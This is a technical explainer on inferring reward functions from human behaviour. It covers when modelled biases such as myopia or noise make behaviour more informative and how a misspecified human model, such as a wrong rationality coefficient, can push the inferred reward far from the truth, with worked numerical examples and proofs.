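# Human biases in reward inference: when modelling them makes behaviour more informative, and when a wrong model hurts

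## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where the human model enters

Reward inference estimates a person's reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants, from what the person does or judges. Inverse reinforcement learning does this from demonstrations, such as recordings of someone driving or steering a robot arm. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields independently arrived at closely related equations.

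Every method that infers a reward from behaviour needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. People are often short-sighted or over-optimistic, and many mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A learner that models these biases correctly can sometimes learn more about the reward from biased behaviour than from flawless behaviour, but if it models them wrongly, its estimate can end up less accurate than it was before it saw any data.

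### A decision written as numbers

Suppose someone leaves the office hungry, with a donut shop next door and a café past the corner. The standard model of this situation is a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the places the person can be in (the office door, the corner, the donut shop, the café), and its *actions* are the moves available in each. Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. The *reward* is a number assigned to each step, say 4 for the donut, 0 for walking and θ for the café meal. The reward parameter θ is the unknown number (in larger problems, several numbers) that determines the person's reward function. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

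The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted reward the person can expect from there onwards. The Bellman update computes it by looking one step ahead:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′; θ) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum to the right of the maximum is the value of a single action, usually written Q(s, a). Repeating the update in every state until the values stop changing gives the best attainable values, and a rational person picks the action with the highest Q. The corner is worth θ, because the café is one step away. With γ = 0.9, walking on from the office door is therefore worth 0.9θ, while the donut is worth 4. Someone with θ = 6 walks on, because 5.4 is more than 4, and someone with θ = 3 stops for the donut, because 2.7 is less than 4.

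A *planner* maps a reward parameter θ to the policy a person with that reward would follow. "Maximise discounted reward" is one example. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) centre their analysis in *Human irrationality* on the planner. Biases fit naturally in the planner, because a short-sighted person and a far-sighted one can share the same θ and still behave differently. The learner is the algorithm that infers the reward, and the *human model* is the planner it assumes the person uses.

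### Why not copy the person instead

Imitation learning fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, without modelling what the person wants. But that policy is specific to the environment where the recordings were made. If the donut shop moves across town, a copied policy can't guide the learner to the new location, whereas a learner with the reward can rerun the Bellman update. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir called the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also argue for learning the reward because the designer often does not know the environment in which the system will have to act.

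Rawat and Rust describe an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little over time that economists could not tell from past purchases alone what a lower tax would do. Instead, they estimated what car buyers want and used those estimates to predict how buyers would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

A second reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that a copy reproduces the person's mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could correctly predict every cigarette this person smokes without learning what they value.

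Inferring a reward helps with transfer to new environments only under some conditions, though. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods 100 demonstrations by simulated experts and measured each method's worst shortfall in performance across 1,000 unseen environments. The shortfall was 2.86 for a reward inferred when the learner could choose among ten varied environments for its demonstrations, and 4.91 for an imitation method trained across varied environments. With demonstrations from only one environment, it was 18.18 for an inferred reward and 15.05 for a cloned policy. This suggests that much of the gain comes from seeing the expert in different circumstances.

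The underlying difficulty is that the true reward is usually not *identifiable* from behaviour in one fixed environment, meaning that even unlimited data would not single it out under a given human model. Rawat and Rust point to an extreme case in which the analyst sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. This "reward" fits the behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions once the transition probabilities change.

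### From actions to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir cast the inference as an application of Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior P(θ), observes a sequence of states and actions ξ, and computes the posterior:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′)

The human model enters through P(ξ | θ). For each candidate θ, the assumed planner yields a policy, and the learner multiplies the probabilities that policy gives to the observed actions. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, they cancel because they do not depend on θ. Many later algorithms keep only the θ that makes the data most probable, an approach that Hong and colleagues note is easier to scale to large problems.

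A human model with no room for error would be brittle, since one slip by the person would give the true θ a probability of zero. The usual remedy is to assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, or noisily rational:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1. In the street example with β = 1, someone with θ = 3 takes the donut with probability 0.79 and someone with θ = 6 with probability 0.20. A learner that started with even odds between θ = 3 and θ = 6 and then saw the person take one donut would put the probability of θ = 6 at 0.20.

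This formula became the default partly because several lines of reasoning lead to it. In the economic derivation, the person maximises exactly but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the person's choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the formula as the distribution that assumes least about someone who settles for a reward within some margin of the best. They also show that it applies to more than demonstrations, including choosing between two options, pushing a robot to correct its path, and switching it off. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites another derivation, from an agent that must use resources to find out which actions are good. Ramachandran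 and Amir chose their own exponential form because it fitted their assumptions and "is easy to reason with".

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, observe that reward-based models can learn from little data and tend to carry over to new environments, whereas imitation needs a great deal of data from the target environment. They object that Boltzmann-rationality treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Suppose a commuter takes the longer route A four days in a row. If the reward is already known, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as before.

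A *bias* is a systematic departure from reward-maximising behaviour. Unlike noise, it does not average out as the data grow.

Boltzmann rationality remains the default human model despite the criticism. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) still models demonstrations as Boltzmann-rational, with a separate β for each feature to represent how much attention the person pays to it. Under this model, demonstrations alone cannot distinguish a feature the person overlooked from one the person does not care about, because both lead to the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also uses the Boltzmann formula, but warns that it describes an inability to optimise and does not model someone who is still learning.

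### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Psychologists describe biases in words, often loosely. Chan and colleagues made them comparable by modelling each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman update, with a parameter that sets the strength of the change.

| Part of the update | Bias | Replacement | Effect of the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noise (Boltzmann) | Average of the action values x, weighted by exp(βx) | Large β restores the maximum |
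| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | P(s′) raised to the power n, rescaled to sum to 1 | n = 1 is accurate; with large n the world seems deterministic |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | P(s′) × exp(ω × value of that outcome), rescaled | ω = 0 is accurate; positive ω inflates the chance of good outcomes |
| Reward | Loss aversion | log(1 + gain) for gains, −c × log(1 + loss) for losses | With large c, avoiding losses dominates |
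| Sum of present and future | Remembering only the peak | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) | Near α = 1 only the best single moment counts |
| Discount | Myopia | A smaller γ, or only h rounds of the update | γ = 0 or h = 1 leaves only the immediate reward |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) | k = 0 means no discounting |

If the café is sometimes full, an optimist walks on because they overestimate the chance of a free table, and a myopic person stops for the donut because they discount the meal, which is one step further away, too heavily. Hyperbolic discounting also makes preferences inconsistent over time. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

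The loss-aversion row describes a person who distorts the reward and then plans perfectly. Chan and colleagues note that this is the same as planning perfectly for a different reward. So a learner cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone is loss-averse or is rational and really does mind losses that much, unless it rules out one of the two in advance.

The choice of planner can reverse a conclusion. Evans and colleagues constructed three episodes in which someone chooses a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Inference with a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, which only slightly favours it, but does so even though they chose it less often. Inference without time inconsistency favoured the donut shop and treated the café visit as noise.

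### Measuring information and error

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true θ, −log P(θ | ξ). Lower is better. With two equally likely values of θ, a learner that keeps the prior has a log loss of log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms.

*Mutual information* is how much observing behaviour reduces uncertainty about θ, on average, when the human model is correct:

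I(θ; ξ) = H(θ) − H(θ | ξ)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. When the model is correct, the average log loss equals H(θ | ξ), so mutual information equals the average reduction in log loss relative to the prior.

*KL divergence* measures how far the person's policy π is from the assumed policy q:

D(π ‖ q) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / q(a | s) ]

The divergence is zero when the human model and the person's real behaviour agree. Its value depends on whose actions it averages over. Hong and colleagues use the actions the person really takes, because those are the ones in the data. The divergence therefore becomes very large wherever the model gives almost no probability to an action the person often takes. A mismatch between the human model and the real planner, in type or in parameters, is called *misspecification*. Hong and colleagues ask how far a given divergence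 can move the inferred θ, and they measure the error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true θ.

### Three comparisons

Return to the street, with θ equally likely to be 3 or 6 and β = 1 throughout. One person discounts at 0.9, the correct rate for this problem. Another is myopic and discounts at 0.5. The learner watches a single lunch, and a short calculation gives the average log loss:

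| Person | Human model | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (γ = 0.9) | Correct | 0.51 |
| Myopic (γ = 0.5) | Correct | 0.66 |
| Either | None; keep the prior | 0.69 |
| Myopic (γ = 0.5) | Wrong (assumes γ = 0.9) | 0.78 |

To test whether a bias makes behaviour more informative, we can compare a biased person with a rational one, model both correctly, and measure the mutual information between each person's behaviour and the reward. In this example, myopia makes behaviour less informative, with 0.51 for the myopic person and 0.66 for the rational one. If the café had been worth either 6 or 9, the myopic person's behaviour would have been slightly more informative (0.64 compared with 0.63), because the rational person would then walk on most of the time whichever value was true.

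When we compare a biased person modelled correctly with the same person modelled wrongly (a log loss of 0.66 against 0.78), only the model differs. The correct model never does worse on average, because no other posterior has a lower expected log loss. The size of the gap measures how much a better human model improves the inference. It doesn't show that the bias itself helps. In this street example, modelling the myopia reduces the loss even though the myopia destroys information.

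A wrong model hurts when its inferences are worse than the prior, so a model can be worse than the correct one and still be better than no inference. With a correct model, inference cannot do worse than the prior on average, because mutual information is never negative. A single observation can still mislead (one donut from the myopic person lowers the probability of θ = 6 from 0.50 to 0.44 even when 6 is the truth). A wrong model can do worse than the prior even on average, and here it does, at 0.78 against 0.69. Observing more lunches would not help. A myopic person with θ = 6 stops for a donut about 73% of the time, which the wrong model can explain far better with θ = 3, so each further lunch tends to make the learner surer of the wrong answer.

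## Proofs that biased behaviour can reveal more than optimal behaviour

Without random error, myopia in the street example can either fully reveal θ, the café's value, or hide it, depending on which values are possible. Someone who discounts at 0.9 walks on to the café whenever θ is above about 4.4, while someone who discounts at 0.5 walks on only when θ is above 8. If θ is either 6 or 9, the far-sighted person walks on in both cases, so an observer learns nothing. The myopic person takes the donut at 6 and walks on at 9, so a single choice reveals θ. If θ is either 3 or 6, the far-sighted person's choice reveals it, but the myopic person's doesn't because they take the donut in both cases.

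So a bias helps when it makes a person behave differently under rewards that would lead an optimal person to behave the same way. Chan and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea in 2021. They assume the learner always has the correct model of the human, and they measure the mutual information between θ and the person's whole policy.

### The most that a policy can reveal

Behaviour cannot remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with, which is log |Θ| if θ has |Θ| equally likely values. A deterministic planner, one that always picks the same action in a given state, has a second limit. With |A| actions in each of |S| states, only |A|^|S| deterministic policies exist, and a choice from that list carries at most |S| log |A|. Writing π for the policy, the two limits together give

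I(θ; π) ≤ min( log |Θ|, |S| log |A| )

Two states with two actions each allow only four deterministic policies, so observing one can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the reward, however many rewards are possible. This limit does not apply to a planner that chooses its actions at random, because its action probabilities can take infinitely many values.

Below the limit, how much the policy reveals depends on how the planner groups the rewards. All the values of θ that lead to the same policy form one group, and a learner who sees the policy learns only which group θ is in. An optimal person's policy groups together all the rewards that make the same actions best. A bias adds information if it splits those groups, but it can also merge rewards that an optimal person's policy would separate, as myopia does when the café is worth 3 or 6.

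### Where optimal behaviour reveals nothing

Chan and colleagues first construct a problem in which one action, a\*, gives a reward of θ in every state and every other action gives 0. θ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to |A|^|S|. Since θ is always positive, the optimal policy takes a\* in every state for every θ, so the mutual information between the policy and θ is zero. A different planner could number the deterministic policies from 1 to |A|^|S| and follow policy number θ. Each value of θ then produces a different policy, so the learner can infer θ exactly and the mutual information reaches its upper limit.

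Nobody behaves like this planner, which uses its actions as a code for θ and, for one value of θ, never takes the rewarded action. Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality "artificial, contrived". The proof shows that optimal behaviour is not always the most informative, but it doesn't show whether any real human bias comes close to the limit.

Their next proof uses Boltzmann-rational behaviour instead. There is one state and two actions, the first paying θ and the second paying 0, with θ a whole number from 1 to |Θ|. An optimal person always takes the first action. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability

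P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

For any positive, finite β, this probability rises strictly with θ, so each reward produces a different policy. The policy therefore reveals the full log |Θ| of information about the reward, while the optimal person's policy reveals none, and |Θ| can be as large as we like.

A learner that copied the optimal person here would do perfectly well without knowing θ. To show that the hidden information can matter, Chan and colleagues construct a problem in which the transition probabilities later change. The reward for arriving in state 1 is θ. The reward for arriving in state 2 is 0 if the person took action 1 and −1 if the person took action 2. At first, action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 to state 2, so an optimal person always takes action 1 and again reveals nothing about θ.

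Then the world changes. Action 1 now leads to state 2 and pays 0. Action 2 leads to state 1 with probability 2/(2i + 1) and otherwise to state 2, where i is a whole number that labels the new world. The expected reward of action 2 is

(2θ − 2i + 1) / (2i + 1)

This is positive if θ is at least i and negative if θ is at most i − 1. In world 2, for instance, action 2 reaches state 1 with probability 0.4 and is worth −0.2 if θ = 1 and +0.2 if θ = 2. A learner must know θ exactly to act well in all of these worlds. The optimal person's earlier behaviour contains no information about θ, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person's policy in the original world determines it.

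### How many choices it takes

These results apply to a learner who knows the exact probability of every action. A real learner sees only a limited number of choices, which makes a large difference even in the one-state problem.

Let θ be 1 or 2 with equal probability, so there is 1 bit to learn. The optimal person takes the first action every time and reveals 0 bits, no matter how long the learner watches. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the first action with probability 0.731 if θ = 1 and 0.881 if θ = 2. Because these probabilities differ, a learner who sees the whole policy learns the full bit, but one who sees a single choice learns only about 0.026 bits.

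Most of the evidence comes from the mistakes. The log odds shift by 0.186 towards θ = 2 each time the person takes the first action, and by 0.814 towards θ = 1 each time they take the second, which gives no reward. On average, the log odds move towards the truth by 0.0826 per choice if θ = 1 and by 0.0671 if θ = 2, which are the KL divergences between the two policies. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, or log odds of 2.94, which takes about 36 choices if θ = 1 and about 44 if θ = 2.

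The amount of noise matters too:

| β | P(first action) if θ = 1 | P(first action) if θ = 2 | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.026 |
| 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.961 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 0.003 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 5, the whole policy still reveals the full bit in theory, but reaching 95% confidence would take about 110 choices if θ = 1 and about 460 if θ = 2. At β = 0.1, the person is so erratic that their choices hardly depend on θ. Information per choice peaks at a β of about 1.6.

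These results assume that the learner knows β. The choice probability depends only on the product βθ, so a person with θ = 2 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with θ = 1 and β = 2. A learner with the wrong β would therefore infer the wrong reward.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) studied the finite case in more detail in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. Their learner asks people which of two items they prefer, and it knows each person's β. They proved that with unlimited random comparisons the posterior converges to the true reward for any positive, finite β. The proof uses the argument above, that each answer is expected to add a KL divergence to the log odds against any wrong reward. That divergence is always zero at β = 0, and at infinite β it is zero whenever the wrong reward ranks the two items correctly.

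They found that when data is limited, the most useful β depends on what the learner already believes. A learner that doesn't yet know which item is better should ask someone reliable. Once it is fairly sure of the ranking, it learns more about how much better the item is from someone who sometimes picks the worse one. In a simulated restaurant recommendation task with 21 people, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, choosing whom to ask on this basis beat always asking the most rational person.

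### A low bar

These proofs compare biased or noisy people with someone who never makes an error, in problems where the error-free person acts the same way whatever the value of θ. Small changes to the problem can reverse the result. If the second action in the one-state problem had a reward of 1.5 instead of 0, the error-free person would take the first action only if θ = 2, so one choice would reveal the full bit. One choice by the Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would reveal about 0.044 bits.

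Boltzmann-rationality is also random error, not a bias, so the more realistic of the two planners is not evidence about biases such as myopia or optimism. Real people make random errors whether or not they are biased, and it is fairer to compare a noisy person with a bias to a noisy person without one. In the one-state problem, a noisy unbiased person's full policy already reveals everything, so no bias could improve on it. A bias could help only by letting the learner learn faster from limited data, and that advantage may be small, as it was for the noisy myopic person when the café was worth 6 or 9.

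Too much bias can destroy information, just as too much noise does. In the simulations that accompany the proofs, many of the biases made inference worse at extreme settings.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Changing the second payment to 1.5 made optimal behaviour informative without changing the person. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) built a theory around such situations in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Their example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. The learner's task is to find c.

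An optimal doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack, given the patient's records and test results, is at least some threshold c, such as 20%. If every case were clear-cut, an optimal doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell proved that in this situation no method can reliably find c, no matter how many decisions it uses.

Uncertain cases reveal where the doctor draws the line. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

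m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the cases cluster around the doctor's threshold. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The theory also covers systematically suboptimal doctors, such as those who look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best decisions possible from them. If the learner knows what the doctor ignores, the bound keeps the same form, provided that raising c never changes a decision from not treating to treating. If the learner has to infer what the doctor ignores, the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires a further technical condition. In both cases, the learner must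 know how observations relate to the correct decisions, and the doctor must minimise expected loss, which excludes people who distort probabilities or gains and losses.

The extra information here comes from the uncertain cases. The learner can correct for the doctor's limitation, but the theorems do not show that the limitation helps.

### Experts who fall short by a known amount

Another approach models only how large people's mistakes are, not how they make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. For each weaker expert i, the learner knows an upper bound ξᵢ on how far that expert's value can fall below the optimal expert's from any state. It then finds all rewards consistent with what it has seen.

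Suppose the optimal expert takes action 1 where a weaker expert takes action 2, and that they behave identically afterwards. The optimal expert's choice shows only that action 1 pays at least as much as action 2. The weaker expert's choice adds an upper limit, because the difference cannot exceed ξ:

0 ≤ r(action 1) − r(action 2) ≤ ξ

The general theorem extends this to sequences of decisions. For an action a that the optimal expert never takes in state s, let ζ(s, a) be how much worse it is than the optimal action. The sum of ζ over the wrong actions a weaker expert takes, each weighted by its probability and by how often (with discounting) the expert reaches that state, cannot exceed ξᵢ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, observing only the optimal expert allows ζ to be as large as 10. Also observing a weaker expert who always takes a given wrong action, with ξᵢ = 0.5, lowers the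 limit for that action to 0.5.

A weaker expert therefore helps most when they behave very differently from the optimal expert but perform nearly as well. An expert who copies the optimal one adds nothing, and neither does one whose ξ is so large that it excludes no rewards. Poiani and colleagues also showed that the smaller set of rewards can take more data to estimate, especially when the weaker experts spread their choices over many actions. Part of the gain comes from knowing ξ, which someone has to supply.

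Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the need for an optimal expert. Their learner observes only imperfect demonstrators and is given an upper bound on how far each one falls short of optimal. It rules out every reward under which any demonstrator's shortfall would exceed their bound, and keeps the rest. The main assumption is that the bounds are correct, so that they never rule out the true reward.

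Two proven guarantees limit how badly the optimal behaviour could score under any reward that the demonstrators' bounds don't rule out. The first limit is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small bound. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but every reward under which the optimal behaviour would score badly must be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's bound. Demonstrators with different weaknesses can meet this condition together.

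Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method that treats demonstrators as noisily rational barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often. In a small language-model experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

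This is consistent with Laidlaw and Russell's result that a bound on one decision-maker's excess loss is not enough to identify c, even with unlimited data. Kim and colleagues combine several demonstrators, and they guarantee only that optimal behaviour scores well under the rewards that remain, not that they find the true reward. A constant reward always remains, because it makes all behaviour optimal. To choose among the remaining rewards, they pick one that separates the demonstrators as much as possible from a policy known to be worse.

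### People who are still learning

Someone who is still finding out what they like also makes choices that a person choosing optimally would not. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a bandit problem, where a person repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs they do not know at first. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. Once the person has settled on the best option, their choices reveal little about the other options, but their earlier exploration shows how good those options seemed.

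Guo and colleagues proved that an observer can estimate the rewards from this exploration alone if the learner uses certain well-known strategies. They also proved that if the person is expected to try an option N times, the observer's average error for that option is at least 1/(16√N), or 1/16 if N is below 1. Efficient learners soon stop trying bad options, and the number of times they try them grows only with the logarithm of the total number of choices, so the observer learns more slowly when the person is better at learning.

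*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a more pessimistic result under the weaker assumption that the person has *no regret*, meaning that the average reward lost by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. This holds for someone who happens to pick the best option first and never tries another. They would behave the same way whether the other options were worthless or equally good, so no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward. The observer can still do well at identifying the best option by predicting that it is the one the person chose last. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem because the observer knows the person's learning strategy, which involves exploring.

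The result changes if the person is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimates and those estimates converge to the true reward. The observer can then recover the differences in reward by counting how often the person has chosen each option, taking logarithms and dividing by β. The average error shrinks towards zero as long as the person keeps choosing every option often enough. The choices stay informative because the noise continues after the learning has finished, as in the one-state problem.

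Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead infer how much better the person currently *believes* one option is than another. They assume the person chooses each option with a probability that depends on its estimated payoff and on how uncertain that estimate is. The observer does not see the payoffs, but can work out the uncertainty from how often the person has tried each option, given the person's prior uncertainty and the noise in the payoffs. If the observer also knows the choice probabilities, it can calculate the believed differences exactly. With estimated probabilities, the method works while the person is still exploring. Once the person has almost settled on one option, very different beliefs produce nearly the same choices, so a small error in an estimated probability can become a large error in the inferred belief.

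## How far a wrong human model can push the inferred reward

Most of the proofs so far assume the learner has a correct model of the person. Any real human model is somewhat wrong, and Hong and colleagues proved that a slightly wrong model can produce either a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. Their first theorem shows that people can behave almost exactly as the model predicts while the reward inferred from their behaviour is still far off. Their second theorem, which they consider more important, gives a condition under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

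### Tiny deviations around the observed actions

The negative theorem concerns continuous actions. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and θ is either 0 or 1. In the human model, a person with θ = 0 favours low settings, with probability density 2(1 − a) at setting a, and a person with θ = 1 favours high ones, with density 2a. The learner starts with even odds and sees a single setting, 0.9. The densities there are 0.2 and 1.8, so the learner now gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.9.

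Suppose that people with θ = 1 follow the model, but people with θ = 0 depart from it in an interval of width 0.0001 around 0.9, where the density of their settings is 20 instead of 0.2. An observer who knew this would conclude the opposite from the same dial setting, with odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of θ = 0. The KL divergence between a person with θ = 0 and the model is still only about 0.007, because such a person sets the dial inside the interval just 0.2% of the time. Making the interval a hundred times narrower reduces the divergence to about 0.00007 without changing either conclusion, and a narrow enough interval can make the divergence as small as we like.

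Hong and colleagues do this for a whole set of observations. They change the person's behaviour only in a tiny region around each observed action, so that inference with the correct planner would give the true θ while inference with the human model gives a distant one. The construction requires continuous actions. A discrete action can't be divided into ever smaller regions, and unless it is very rare, a change in its probability large enough to reverse the inference also produces a noticeable divergence.

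Statisticians already knew of a similar problem. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) compare two models of a quantity between 0 and 1 after a single observation at 0.5. The second model is the same as the first, except that for nearly all parameter values, observations in a narrow interval around 0.5 are a billion times less likely. The posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5 under the first model and close to 1 under the second. Owhadi et al. found that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, which fits the contrast between continuous and discrete actions.

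The construction is adversarial because it bases the person's deviations on data already recorded. A real person's biases exist before the learner records anything, and the person's actions would rarely land in regions this small. If the person with the dial kept setting it, each new setting would shift the log odds towards the true θ by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.00 if they followed the model exactly. Psychological biases also affect a much broader range of behaviour. Myopia, for example, changes what someone does whenever a reward is delayed, and has no special effect at a dial setting of 0.9.

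Owhadi and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that worst-case analysis of Bayesian inference always lets the worst case depend on the data, so anyone who rejects their construction for that reason must reject the whole method. They also show that the deviations need not be extreme. In one example, the learner estimates the probability that a quantity exceeds 0.75, and the highest estimate that any permitted prior can give before seeing data is 0.5. Even if every model must agree with a reference model about the probability of each data point to within a factor of 1.1, the highest possible estimate rises to 0.87 after 10 observations and 0.99 after 25, because small errors in the same direction multiply.

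This reply succeeds against anyone who wants a guarantee for one particular data set and every possible deviation, but it is weaker as a prediction about people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong and colleagues to support the claim that reward inference can be "highly brittle" when the human model is wrong. That summarises their first theorem fairly but leaves out the second.

### A bound on the error

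Write q(a | s; θ) for the human model, π for the policy the person actually follows, θ\* for the person's true reward parameter and θ̂ for the one the learner infers. The second theorem assumes that log q(a | s; θ) is *strongly concave* in θ with some constant c > 0. This means that, as θ varies, the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is −c. The larger c is, the faster the data become improbable as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. Under this assumption,

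‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) D(π ‖ q_θ\*)

Here D is the KL divergence between the person's policy and the policy the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states in the data. If a better human model halves D, the bound on the squared error halves too.

The inequality is easiest to derive for a very large sample. The learner then chooses the θ that maximises the expected log-likelihood,

L(θ) = E[log q(a | s; θ)]

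where the average is over the states in the data and the actions the person really takes in them. Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017) review the statistics behind this step in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*. Huber proved in 1967 that a maximum-likelihood estimate still settles down when the model is wrong, and Akaike pointed out five years later that it settles on the parameter that minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution to the assumed one. Statisticians call this the *pseudo-true* parameter. The theory requires that there be only one.

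Because L curves downwards at least as sharply as the parabola and θ̂ is at its peak, moving from θ̂ to θ\* must lower L by at least a certain amount:

(c/2) ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ L(θ̂) − L(θ\*)

The gap on the right is a difference between two KL divergences, because the average of log π appears in both and cancels:

L(θ̂) − L(θ\*) = D(π ‖ q_θ\*) − D(π ‖ q_θ̂)

The last term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger, so the gap is at most D(π ‖ q_θ\*). Multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem. Hong and colleagues' printed proof is different, and in its last step they label a term a KL divergence even though it is averaged under a different policy. The large-sample argument avoids that step.

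The two theorems don't conflict. The second one fixes the person's planner first and then averages over everything the person does, so a deviation that affects 0.2% of actions adds very little to the average. A small sample can still mislead the learner, either by chance or by an adversary's design.

### The one-state example with a wrong β

In the one-state problem from the previous section, the first action has reward θ and the second has reward 0. Suppose the person has θ = 1 and β = 1, and so takes the first action with probability 0.731. The learner wrongly assumes β = 0.5 and considers values of θ between 1 and 2.

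Under the learner's model, someone with θ = 1 would take the first action with probability 0.622. Someone with θ = 2 would take it with probability 0.731, as often as the real person does. Given enough data, the learner therefore infers θ = 2, a squared error of 1.

The KL divergence at the true θ is

0.731 log(0.731 / 0.622) + 0.269 log(0.269 / 0.378) = 0.0263

The second derivative of the log-likelihood is −β²p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of the first action. With β = 0.5, the curvature is smallest in magnitude at θ = 2, which gives c = 0.0492. The bound is 2 × 0.0263 / 0.0492, or about 1.07, slightly above the actual error.

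Even a divergence of 0.0263 can make the learner confident in the wrong value. If only θ = 1 (the true value) and θ = 2 are possible, each choice moves the log odds towards θ = 2 by 0.0263 on average, so the learner is 95% sure of θ = 2 after about 112 choices. Its log loss is then 3.0, worse than the 0.69 it would have had by keeping its prior. With the correct β, it would have been 95% sure of θ = 1 after about 36 choices.

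The learner could not discover its mistake by checking how well the model fits, because with θ = 2 the model reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly. It could not calculate the divergence in the theorem either, because that is measured at the true θ, which the learner doesn't know.

Villin and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for people whose choices depend only on the product of the rationality coefficient and the reward. A learner that assumes the wrong coefficient infers the true reward multiplied by the ratio of the real coefficient to the assumed one, no matter how many demonstrations it receives. Here that ratio is 1/0.5 = 2.

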